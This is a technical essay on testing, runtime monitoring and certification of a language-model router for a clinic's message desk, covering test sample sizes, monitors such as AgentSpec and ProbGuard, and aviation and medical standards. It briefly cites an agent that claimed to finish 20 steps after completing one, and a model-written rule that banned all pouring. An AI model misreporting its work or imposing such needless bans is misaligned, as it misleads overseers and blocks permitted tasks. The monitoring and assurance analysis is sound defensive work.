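Useful mutants of the clinic's code would swap the destinations of "nurse" and "renewal", or treat an unknown drug as uncontrolled. Each mutant runs with scripted labels and should fail at least one test. Kahani and Bagherzadeh propose similar faults in the workflow graph, such as deleting a tool or redirecting a handoff, but leave the experiment for later work.

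Faults in the router's prompt are just as easy to make:

- delete the sentence about worsening symptoms
- swap the descriptions of renewals and appointments
- move "renewal" to the top of the list of branches
- leave out the patient's recent prescriptions

Each of these needs the live model, and the results are less clear-cut than for code. If the original prompt gets 48 of 50 urgent messages right and the prompt without the sentence about worsening symptoms gets 47, the extra miss could easily be due to chance.

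A mutant like this probably survives either because the test set contains too few messages about worsening symptoms or because the model handles them correctly without the sentence. The clinic can find out which by adding 30 such messages and running both prompts again. If the results still don't differ, the sentence may have no effect, and anyone who relies on it as a safeguard should know that.

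### How many urgent messages?

Suppose the router handles n urgent messages correctly and misses none. If its true miss rate were p and the messages were independent, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim at 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the clinic needs that chance to be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a miss rate of 0.5%, n is 598. For 0.05%, it is 5,990. A convenient approximation is 3/p.

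Only 2% of the clinic's messages are urgent, so a random sample needs about 30,000 messages, or 30 days' worth, to include 598 urgent ones. Somebody has to find the urgent ones without relying on the router, because the test must include those the router missed. Starting with the messages of patients who later needed emergency care would greatly reduce the reading, but it would leave out urgent messages from patients who recovered or went elsewhere.

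The same formula gives the smallest test that could show each of the limits in the clinic's specification:

| Misroute | Limit | Messages with no error | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent message to renewal or appointment | 0.17% | 1,796 urgent | 90 days |
| Urgent message to clerk | 5% | 59 urgent | 3 days |
| Non-urgent message to nurse | 6.1% | 48 non-urgent | under a day |
| Renewal request to appointment | 2.4% | 122 renewal requests | under a day |

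The table leaves out the limit of zero for controlled drugs because no sample could show that the limit is met. The evidence for that is the exhaustive check of the guard and the proof that every path to a renewal goes through the guard.

Real routers make mistakes, so the clinic should plan for longer tests. Showing a miss rate below 0.5% takes 947 urgent messages if the clinic allows one miss, and about 1,260 if it allows two. A test that allows no misses also often fails good routers. A router with a true miss rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of handling 598 messages without a miss.

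The clinic must set the number of messages and the allowance for misses before testing. If a developer sees a miss, edits the prompt and reruns the same messages, a clean result mainly shows that the edit worked for that message. The clinic needs test messages that nobody has used to write or adjust the prompt, and it must rerun them when the model changes.

### Why ten wordings are not ten trials

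Having a language model reword real urgent messages adds much less information to a test than collecting messages from new patients. A router that correctly handles one description of an asthma attack will probably handle nine rewordings of it too. So if a team tests ten versions of each of 60 real messages and the router handles all 600 correctly, the team can't rely on the miss rate below 0.5% that the formula gives.

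Statisticians estimate the loss with a correlation ρ between the results for versions of the same case. With m versions of each case, n results are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 600 results in groups of ten:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent messages | Miss rate the test can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | above 0.5% |
| 0.5 | about 109 | above 2.7% |
| 1 | 60 | above 4.9% |

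If the router made no mistakes, the results can't be used to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count 60 cases. Running one message many times measures how random the router is on that message, but it doesn't add patients to the sample.

*Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) describes Neo, a system whose agents generate varied conversations to test a financial assistant for online sellers. Such conversations can uncover faults that a fixed test set misses. But they aren't a random sample of real users' messages, so a clean result on 598 of them doesn't support a claim about those messages.

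### Failure rates too low to test

For some systems, no practical amount of testing is enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester would wait on average about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

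Fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the failure rate doesn't solve this. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Such a trend is even less reliable for a router's prompt, because a sentence that corrects one misroute can cause others.

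Multiplying the failure rates of separate programs is another shortcut that works only if the programs fail independently. Two routers that each missed one urgent message in 1,000 would then both miss the same message only once in a million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. The clinic's second check may also share the router's mistakes, and showing directly that both miss only one message in a million would take about three million urgent messages.

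Their argument is weaker for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If inputs arrive once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion target falls to 1.32 years. They warn that this estimate is optimistic, because somebody also has to check each answer. The clinic's router is a slow system. A model could label 1,796 saved messages in an afternoon, but nurses need much longer to agree on the right labels.

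Researchers disagree about the limits of such measurements. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that people can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, and that teams that only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The clinic's strictest measurable limit, one miss in 600 urgent messages, is modest enough to be consistent with both views.

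Aviation relies on structural coverage partly because the failure rates it needs are too low to measure. By contrast, a learned router's misroutes are common enough to count, and coverage of the code around it reaches 100% after only a few tests. Measuring the router's failure rate becomes impractical, however, if the clinic sets a much stricter limit. To show at 95% confidence that the router misses fewer than one urgent patient in ten years, the clinic would need about 219,000 urgent messages without a miss, which would take 30 years to arrive.

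## What can be checked while the agent is running?

The clinic can use a clean test result to estimate how often its router will fail, but not to tell whether it is failing on the message that has just arrived. Control engineers have the same problem with any component that is too complicated to verify. They often let that component run the system and keep a simpler, verified one ready to take over.

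### Taking over from a component nobody can verify

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct but can't prove that the fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item, and a short verified program then checks the order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

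A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, so Sha's Simplex architecture uses a weaker test, which allows a command if the simple controller can still handle the resulting state. In the Boeing 777, the sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range where a second controller, based on the older 747's, could take over. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

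ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets out a similar arrangement, called runtime assurance, mainly for drones. (ASTM is a standards organization.) One of its examples is a system on F-16 fighters that leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then flies a recovery manoeuvre and hands control back. The clinic has a rough counterpart for each part:

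| Part | F-16 | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function, which nobody has verified | Pilot | Language-model router |
| Safety monitor | Predicts a collision with the ground | Guard table and rules about the order of steps |
| Switch | Gives control to the autopilot | Code that selects the next step |
| Recovery function | Climbs away from the ground | Sends the case to the clerk |

### The safe region of a conversation

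The F-16's monitor can calculate how close the aircraft is to the ground, but no formula measures how close a patient's message is to harm. There is also little warning in a conversation, since a single tool call can issue a prescription. The clinic's monitor therefore has to check that call before it runs.

ASTM's definition of coverage helps to show what the clinic can still monitor. Let M be the situations in which a monitor can reliably detect trouble, and R the situations in which a recovery function can keep the system safe. Runtime assurance limits the system's behaviour only in the situations that belong to both:

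coverage = M ∩ R

At the clinic, R is large, because a clerk can deal with almost any message while the office is open and the queue is short. M is much smaller, because code can detect a controlled drug or a skipped guard table but not worsening asthma. The patient who has used the inhaler every hour is therefore in R but outside M, and would be even if the clinic hired a second clerk.

ASTM also advises designers to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and not to use a monitor as a substitute for good design. A monitor that sent every doubtful message to the clerk would soon overload the recovery function.

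### Rules that run before an action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for rules that code enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The clinic could write its rule about renewals like this:

```
rule @renewal_needs_table
trigger renew
check
    !passed_guard_table
enforce
    invoke_action(send_to_clerk)
end
```

The response runs only if every condition in the check is true. It can stop the agent, ask a person, run a chosen action or have the language model reconsider. The last option is the weakest because the model may propose the same thing again.

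AgentSpec hooks into the loop of LangChain, a widely used agent library, at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. If the app's "repeat my last order" button calls the renewal function directly, the call bypasses this loop and no rule runs. A check inside the renewal function would still run.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. They report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe executions, but the rules flagged 333 (79%) of the 422 cases in which the agent tried to run code. The 90% figure seems to leave out two categories in which the agent ran code without the requested bug, which gives 333 of 364, or 91%. People who inspected the flagged programs then allowed 58 of them as harmless.

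With a simulated household robot, AgentSpec's rules eliminated hazardous actions in all ten categories, and the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But people wrote the rules from the test sets' own descriptions of the risks, so the results show that AgentSpec can enforce rules against risks people have already identified.

OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules, with mixed results. When asked to prevent unsafe pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent, so such checks are rarely too slow to include.

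Checking a rule about the order of steps requires a record of earlier steps. AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary code that can inspect the run so far, while Agentproof runs the small automata described earlier on live events. Xavier and colleagues let each violation trigger a warning, a block, a halt or an escalation. The clinic has to save the automaton's state with the case, or a restart would erase the record that the case had passed the guard table.

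### Predicting a violation

A rule that triggers just before a collision may be too late to prevent it. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; previously named Pro2Guard) describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier. In its household example, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor represents each moment as three yes-or-no facts: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long.

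From recorded runs, it builds a Markov chain. If n(s) is the number of recorded steps out of state s, n(s, t) the number that went to state t, and k(s) the number of states that could sensibly follow s, the estimated probability of going from s to t is

(n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k(s))

The added 1 keeps a possible step from getting a probability of zero just because no recorded run contained it. The monitor then calculates the probability of never reaching the forbidden state and intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold θ. It can stop the robot or add a warning to the model's prompt.

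The ProbGuard team tested both responses on household tasks with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024:

| Response | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most of the harm, largely by stopping the agent from completing its tasks. About 87% of its runs were apparently safe but incomplete. The warning let the agent do far more useful work, but the model could ignore it.

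The same method predicted violations in a driving simulator, whose software doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.3 it raised no alarms on safe drives, but in one scenario its warning came only a hundredth of a second before the violation. The earliest warning in the study came 38.66 seconds before a violation, at θ = 0.7, but at that setting the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

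Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs, but according to the paper's analysis, estimating the probability of a violation to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence takes at least 185 runs and sometimes far more. Each calculation took 430 milliseconds on average, though storing the answers in advance cut this to under 50 milliseconds.

ProbGuard suits dangers that build up over several steps, but the clinic's worst error doesn't develop that way. The monitor would put a routine inhaler request and the worsening patient's request in the same state: label "renewal", identity verified, drug not controlled. It would calculate the same risk for both, so no threshold could stop one without stopping the other. Adding a fact such as "symptoms are getting worse" to the state would help only if some component could detect it reliably.

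### What 15 scenarios can show

AgentVerify, the checker that treats a language model as a source of arbitrary choices, can monitor a run live and check the record more thoroughly afterward. In an April 2026 preprint, its developers tested both methods on 15 scenarios they had constructed, some of which spread a violation over several steps. AgentSpec and ProbGuard have stronger publication records, since peer-reviewed software engineering conferences accepted both for 2026.

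The preprint's live monitor, the part that could have stopped an agent, was correct on only 1 of the 15 scenarios. The developers explain that many violations spanned more steps than it could track. Simple conditions on each action were correct on 12. The headline accuracy of 86.7% (13 of 15) is for the check after the run.

The live monitor detected 1 out of 15 violations, which suggests that, even allowing for chance, it would detect fewer than about a third of violations like these. The later check detected 13 out of 15, but the sample is too small to establish that it is good, because its true rate could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The sample is also too small to show whether the later check is better than the simple conditions, since their results differ by one scenario. Running everything three times did not make the sample larger, because the scenarios were the same each time.

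The separate scores for easy and hard scenarios are also hard to reconcile with the counts. The preprint reports 95.33% for eight easy scenarios, but no whole number of detections in 24 runs gives that percentage.

### When the router should abstain

A router can also abstain when its confidence score is low. This score could be a measure such as the probability the model gives its chosen label or the share of repeated runs that return that label. The score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so that about 90% of labels with a score of 0.9 are correct.

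The clinic needs scores that are lower on the messages the router gets wrong, especially the urgent ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. Router A, which never chose the nurse, routed 980 of 1,000 messages correctly. If it gave every message a score of 0.98, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the 20 urgent messages from the rest.

Each extra 1% of abstention sends ten more messages a day to the clerk. Suppose the router sends one urgent message to renewals or appointments every ten days, or 0.1 a day, and the clerk recognises 80% of those that reach the queue. If each review takes three minutes, the cost of finding one patient depends on which ten messages the router holds back:

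| Ten messages held back each day | Urgent misroutes among them | Reviews per patient found | Clerk's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.001 a day | 12,500 | 625 hours |
| The lowest-scoring 1%, if it contains half the misroutes | 0.05 a day | 250 | 12.5 hours |
| The next 1%, if it contains another tenth | 0.01 a day | 1,250 | 62.5 hours |

Most clinics would probably accept 12.5 hours of work to find a patient who needs care today. To judge any extra 1%, the clinic has to know how many urgent misroutes those ten messages contain, how many of them the clerk would recognise in time, how harmful a miss is, and how much work the reviews take and delay they cause for everyone else in the queue. The number of misroutes is the hardest to determine, because the clinic needs a collection of urgent messages that the router got wrong.

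The threshold should also differ between branches. If the router chooses "nurse" with a low score, sending the message to the clerk could delay an urgent patient, so it is safer to send it to the nurse anyway. Abstaining makes more sense when the low-scoring choice is a renewal or an appointment.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label, it gives a set of plausible ones, and the router acts alone only if the set contains exactly one. (Researchers also use the method to forecast a system's future states, as the ProbGuard team mentions.)

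The clinic starts with n labelled messages that nobody used to build the router. For each, it calculates s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the router gave to the correct label. It chooses an acceptable error rate α, sorts the values of s from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a new message, the set includes every label whose own value of 1 − p is no larger than that cut-off. If the old and new messages come from the same source in no special order, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

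That probability is an average over all messages. With α = 1%, about ten sets a day can omit the correct label. The guarantee would still hold if all ten were for urgent messages, which would be half of the clinic's urgent messages that day.

The clinic can calculate a separate cut-off from urgent messages alone. For its limit of one miss in 600, it would need at least 599 of them, which would take about 30 days to collect. A test of the same limit required 1,796 urgent messages without a miss. The conformal guarantee needs fewer because it also averages over the samples the clinic might have collected. With 599 messages, there is about a 37% chance that the cut-off is too loose and the true miss rate exceeds the limit. Reducing that chance to 5% would again take 1,796 messages.

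The guarantee also fails when the messages or the model change. In flu season, patients may describe breathing problems in ways that were rare in the summer sample, and a provider's update may alter every score. The clinic could watch for sudden changes in the abstention rate, but a new model can make different mistakes without changing that rate. A nurse could also review a small random sample of the messages that the router handled alone. This would reveal a large change but would rarely catch an error that happens once in ten days.

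### Stopping without leaving a mess

A limit on steps or spending prevents an agent from running forever, but stopping can be dangerous. If the monitor halts the household robot outside the kitchen while the stove is on, a fire becomes likely. At the clinic, a run that simply ends at its step limit leaves a patient waiting for a reply. To stop safely, the system has to put the case in the clerk's queue, record which actions have already happened, and prevent any delayed step from issuing a prescription later.

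Some rules require an action, and a missing action produces no event for a monitor to check. For traffic rules, ProbGuard's monitor starts a countdown and reports a violation if the required action hasn't happened by the end. The countdown uses the car's control cycles, which come every tenth of a second. An agent's steps come at irregular intervals, or not at all if it is stuck, so the clinic should use a clock that runs outside the agent.

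Crashes raise a different problem. Suppose the program dies just after the pharmacy accepts a renewal but before the clinic saves the result. If the framework restarts the whole step, it may send the renewal again. A safer order is:

1. Save the planned renewal with an identifier based on the case.
2. Send the renewal to the pharmacy with that identifier.
3. Save the pharmacy's reply.

If the program finds a plan without a reply after a restart, it can ask the pharmacy what happened or resend the request with the same identifier. Resending works only if the pharmacy discards duplicates, as with retries after a time-out. The program should also reuse the saved label instead of calling the model again, since a different answer could send a half-finished case down another branch. But if the patient has written again, the router needs to read the new message before the program does anything else.

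### What the monitor has to see

A monitor can only check the events it receives, so if the log entry for a renewal is missing, it may treat the renewal as if it never happened. Numbering the events in each case makes gaps visible, and a missing number should stop automatic renewals until somebody finds the cause. ASTM similarly requires designers to detect and handle failures in the monitoring components themselves.

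The events should come from the code that carries out an action, not from the model's description of it. An agent that reported finishing all 20 steps after completing only one would have passed a monitor that relied on its report. For each routing decision, the clinic should save the time, the message, the model version, the raw reply, the confidence score, the values in the guard table and the selected step. These logs contain medical information, so they need the same protection as patients' records.

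### A wrong branch that every rule allows

Even complete logs wouldn't expose the error in the inhaler patient's renewal. Every step is permitted and comes in the right order, so a monitor that only checks whether the sequence is permitted records a successful run.

Daily totals might reveal a larger failure. If the router normally sends about 80 messages a day to the nurse and the number drops to 40, somebody should investigate. But the daily count would vary by about nine in either direction by chance, so one missed patient could easily go unnoticed. The clinic could also look for patients who needed emergency care soon after an automatic renewal. This would be too late to help those patients, but it would find some of the misrouted urgent messages the clinic needs to improve the router.

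## Can an agent's routing be certified?

The clinic now has a guard table, a proof about its workflow graph, test results and monitoring logs. A certifier would have to decide whether this evidence is enough for a stated use. Aviation authorities approve software only as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment, so code that is acceptable in a cabin display may not be acceptable in a flight control. Likewise, the clinic's router could be certified only as part of a message desk that uses it for particular patients and actions.

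### What DO-178C and IEC 61508 require

DO-178C, the current guidance for aircraft software, sets the amount of work by the worst effect a failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, which are results that the developers must show evidence for. Someone other than the author has to check some of them:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Independent check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
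| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Many of the objectives concern traceability. For the clinic's rule against renewing controlled drugs automatically, the developers would link the rule to row 3 of the guard table, that row to the code that implements it, and the code to a test with a controlled drug. An assessor can also follow the links backwards from any line of code to the requirement it serves. Developers have to remove or justify code that serves no requirement.

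The language-model router breaks this chain in both directions. The clinic can link "urgent messages go to the nurse" to a sentence in the prompt and to some test messages, but not to the part of the model that treats hourly inhaler use as a warning sign. In the other direction, the clinic has no requirement that corresponds to most of what the model can do, such as writing poems. In a conference paper, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA, 2026) says more generally that passing requirements down from the system to its parts may not fully describe how a learned component behaves.

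| Demand | Guard table in code | Language model as router |
|---|---|---|
| A requirement for each behaviour | Eight rows cover all 90 combinations | Error limits, a definition of "urgent" and some examples |
| Traceability | From row to code to test, and back | To the prompt and the tests only |
| Rigour set by hazard | More review and stricter coverage | More test messages, if the clinic can collect them |
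| Independence | Another engineer checks the code | Other nurses can check the labels, but nobody can review the model's reasoning line by line |
| Qualified tools | A short script, which the team can test with deliberate faults | Training software that belongs to the provider |
| Controlled change | The clinic approves every edit | Possible only if the clinic controls the model |

The middle column applies only if the guard runs on software of the same quality. The guard usually runs inside an agent framework, and DO-178C applies to all the code that goes into the equipment, including libraries. The 409 framework bugs that Zhang and colleagues studied included wrong branches and steps in the wrong order, so a perfect guard table inside such a framework would probably not satisfy an assessor. The clinic could move the guard into a small separate program and give only that program access to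 the pharmacy system. No framework failure could then result in a forbidden prescription, though one could still lose a patient's message.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, supports this separation. If one program performs functions of different importance, developers must treat the whole program at the level its most demanding function requires, unless they can show that the parts don't interfere. The least demanding of the standard's four safety integrity levels, SIL 1, allows a safety function in frequent use less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

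IEC 61508 is a useful comparison, though it wasn't written for message desks. The clinic tolerates one urgent message a month going to renewals or appointments. That is one failure in 720 hours, about 140 times the maximum rate SIL 1 allows. Showing by tests alone that the router stays below the SIL 1 limit would take about 34 years of urgent messages without a miss.

IEC 61508 also lists software techniques and grades how suitable each is at each safety integrity level (SIL). From SIL 2 upwards, the 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults and against systems that reconfigure themselves while running. Fault correction is narrower than routing, but an agent that adds steps to its own graph comes close to reconfiguring itself.

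Both regimes also cover the tools that developers rely on. In EASA's simple version of the rule, a tool might not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but it does if a safety-related activity relies on that output unchecked. A language model that drafts the guard table could be acceptable, because engineers can check all 90 combinations. A graph checker such as Agentproof would need more scrutiny if the clinic relied on its pass result. Agentproof uses the names of LangGraph steps to guess which ones involve a person, and a qualification exercise should catch that.

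### New standards for learned components

The aviation industry has worked on this gap for several years. In 2021 SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, published a joint "statement of concerns". It concluded that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

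EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the rules apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, with generative models to follow. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* adds that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

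EASA is updating its guidance faster than its rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its non-binding AI concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, where a person may not be present. The announcement doesn't mention language models, but *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters, reports that the draft includes them, with strict limits on how critical their function may be.

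According to the same summary, EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system. Developers instead have to show that the training data is correct, complete and representative, and that the model copes with cases it hasn't seen. They also declare an operational design domain, a precise description of the conditions the system can handle. The domain partly replaces traceability, because an assessor who can't link an output to a rule can still check that it occurred within the declared limits.

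A declared domain would be useful to the clinic, which could limit the router to messages in English from registered adults and send all others to the clerk. But the patient who has used the inhaler every hour since last night is an English-speaking adult asking about a prescribed drug, so the message that causes the trouble is well inside the domain. The clinic also cannot get the evidence about training data, because the model's provider chose the data and may not publish it.

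The clinic's design also affects which EASA category fits the router. If the router only suggests a branch to a clerk, it resembles Level 1, assistance. If it acts while a person supervises and can override it, it resembles Level 2. An automatic renewal that nobody sees is closer to Level 3, which the proposed rules don't yet cover.

SAE and EUROCAE are also writing a standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The joint committee's slides from that month (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* had listed the end of 2026. The drafts concentrate on models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze before use, and a hosted language model fits neither condition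 well.

Outside aviation, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also called TR 5469, describes methods but sets no requirements. Its scope includes the clinic's arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect against a system that AI controls. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes: technology for which existing safety standards are enough, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no known set of methods is enough. A large language model that judges urgency would probably belong to the third class.

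A successor, TS 22440, will turn this into requirements. BSI says that it applies to all types of AI unless a passage specifies otherwise, and that it gives specific detail on machine learning, so it covers language models, but in less detail. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* notes that developers should use the first part with the functional safety standards for their field. The third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

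ISO (2024) published PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It explains how to apply the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, to AI systems, and includes measures for after a vehicle goes on sale. It doesn't address language models specifically, and a clinic couldn't claim conformity with it, but its approach to safety arguments may be worth borrowing.

A system that changes after approval can meet these documents' requirements only if the developer controls the change. EASA's framework calls for configuration control, monitoring for drift and a process for managing updates. A clinic that runs its own model could meet those requirements by testing each new version before switching. If a provider replaces the model but keeps its name, the clinic no longer has the system the assessor examined.

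### Certificates for learned software

Authorities have certified learned software for narrower tasks. SeeTrue (2026) announced that its software for finding prohibited items in scans of cabin baggage had completed the full test process and been certified by the European Civil Aviation Conference. With this software, security officers can look only at the images it flags. If it misses a knife, no officer looks at the image, much as nobody reads an urgent message that the clinic's router has sent to renewals.

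This is a vendor's announcement, but it shows that authorities can approve a learned component whose misses go unseen. However, the task is easier to test than the clinic's, because testers who pack a knife in a bag know the right answer. The clinic's two nurses disagreed about 14 of 200 messages.

Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA was also close to certifying its first AI systems. One finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference was a cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options. AVweb quotes the assistant's maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying that the pilot still makes the decisions, so the assistant doesn't choose the next step.

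### Medical rules and planned changes

Whether medical device law applies to the clinic's message desk depends on what the desk is for. Software that only books appointments is generally not a medical device, but software that decides which patients need a nurse today may well be one, particularly if a supplier sells it to clinics for that purpose.

IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, has three safety classes. Class A software can't cause an unacceptable risk of injury, class B software could lead to a minor injury, and class C software could lead to death or serious injury. When developers choose the class, they have to assume that the software will fail, however unlikely that seems, but they may take account of safeguards outside the software. A router that can leave a message about an asthma attack unread is therefore class C, unless a safeguard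 outside the software reliably reaches the patient.

The standard also covers software of unknown provenance, meaning software that the developers didn't write under its rules. They have to specify what they need from such a component and check its published list of known faults, which for a database might contain a few hundred entries. A language model has no comparable list, because its provider doesn't know which messages the model will misread.

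The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to approve some changes in advance. A supplier can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the supplier can make the changes in it without a new application. The plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for making and testing them, with pass criteria
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

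The clinic's supplier might plan to retrain a small classifier on new messages every six months. The protocol would require nurses to label the new data and the retrained classifier to catch every urgent message in a test set containing at least 1,796 of them. If it failed, the supplier would return to the old version. This would suit a model that the supplier controls, but it would be much harder to write a plan for "whatever model the provider offers next", because the changes have to be specific enough to test. A plan could perhaps cover a move to a named, fixed version of a hosted model after the same test, but not a switch that the supplier learns about afterwards.

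The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk systems, including risk management, logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy. Its list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, which could apply to the clinic's nurse branch. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

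Meeting these duties won't always involve certification. For emergency triage, the Act lets the provider assess its own system unless another law, such as the one on medical devices, requires an outside body to do it. The Act also has a provision similar to the FDA's plan. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment don't require a second one.

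### An assurance case for the message desk

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. It suits systems like the clinic's, because different parts need different kinds of evidence. The clinic might argue as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The clinic doesn't trust the router, which can only propose a label from a fixed list | Code rejects any other output |
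| No label can cause a renewal that the guard table forbids | Check of all 90 combinations and search of the workflow graph |
| Fewer than 1 in 600 urgent messages go to renewals or appointments | 1,796 urgent test messages without a miss |
| Monitoring catches some of the remaining errors | Rules about the order of steps, daily totals and a nurse's sample |

An assessor should object to the word "trust". The clinic doesn't trust the router with controlled drugs, because the drug's status and the patient's identity come from other systems. But the router's label is the clinic's only source for urgency, and nothing else in the system is likely to correct a wrong label, so the clinic is trusting the router with its most serious hazard. The assessor would then set the router's safety level by that hazard, and the requirements the router can't meet would apply again.

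The claim about guards is true as written, but it covers only forbidden renewals, and the guard table allows the inhaler renewal. A guard limits which actions the router can cause, but it limits harm only if harmful and harmless cases differ in at least one column of the table.

The clinic could add such a column. Before every automatic renewal, the app could ask "Have your symptoms got worse since your last prescription?" and accept only yes or no. Code would send a "yes" to the nurse and a missing answer to the clerk. The new column's three possible values would bring the table to 270 combinations, which a script can still check. If patients answer accurately, the code would then block the dangerous renewal, however the model interpreted their message.

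Some patients will tap "no" to get their prescription sooner. Others may not think of heavier inhaler use as a symptom, and they may be the same people whose messages are misrouted because they mention it only in passing. As with any second check, the clinic would have to test the question on patients whose messages the router got wrong.

The test result has weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't remove. It applies to one model version and one prompt, and it averages over all urgent messages. Suppose 60 of the month's 600 urgent messages are renewal requests. If the one miss allowed each month is always in that group, the miss rate for those patients is 1 in 60, ten times the stated limit. A certifier should ask for a separate result for renewal requests that mention symptoms, even though the clinic would need far longer to collect enough of them.

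Repeated testing weakens the claim further. A router whose miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the clinic tests 12 such versions in a year, each on new messages, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The assurance case should therefore record every version the clinic tested, including those that failed.

Monitoring's contribution is the easiest part of the case to overstate, because the clinic can count only the errors that monitoring catches in time to help the patient. Suppose the clinic has collected only enough messages to show a miss rate below 0.5%, which allows three misses a month, when only one is permitted. Monitoring would then have to catch two of the three. The live rules detect only forbidden steps, so they would catch none of the misses if all three followed allowed branches. A nurse who reviews a sample the next day might find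 one, but possibly too late. The clinic therefore has no evidence that monitoring would catch any errors of this kind in time.

These objections affect some parts of the case more than others. An assessor could reasonably accept that the desk never renews a controlled drug automatically, provided the guard is a small separate program, the drug list is right and the patient chooses the prescription from a list. That conclusion would still hold if the model changed, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's label. For urgent patients, the clinic has only an error rate measured on a particular version, and missing one urgent patient a month would be unacceptable at every level of conventional certification.

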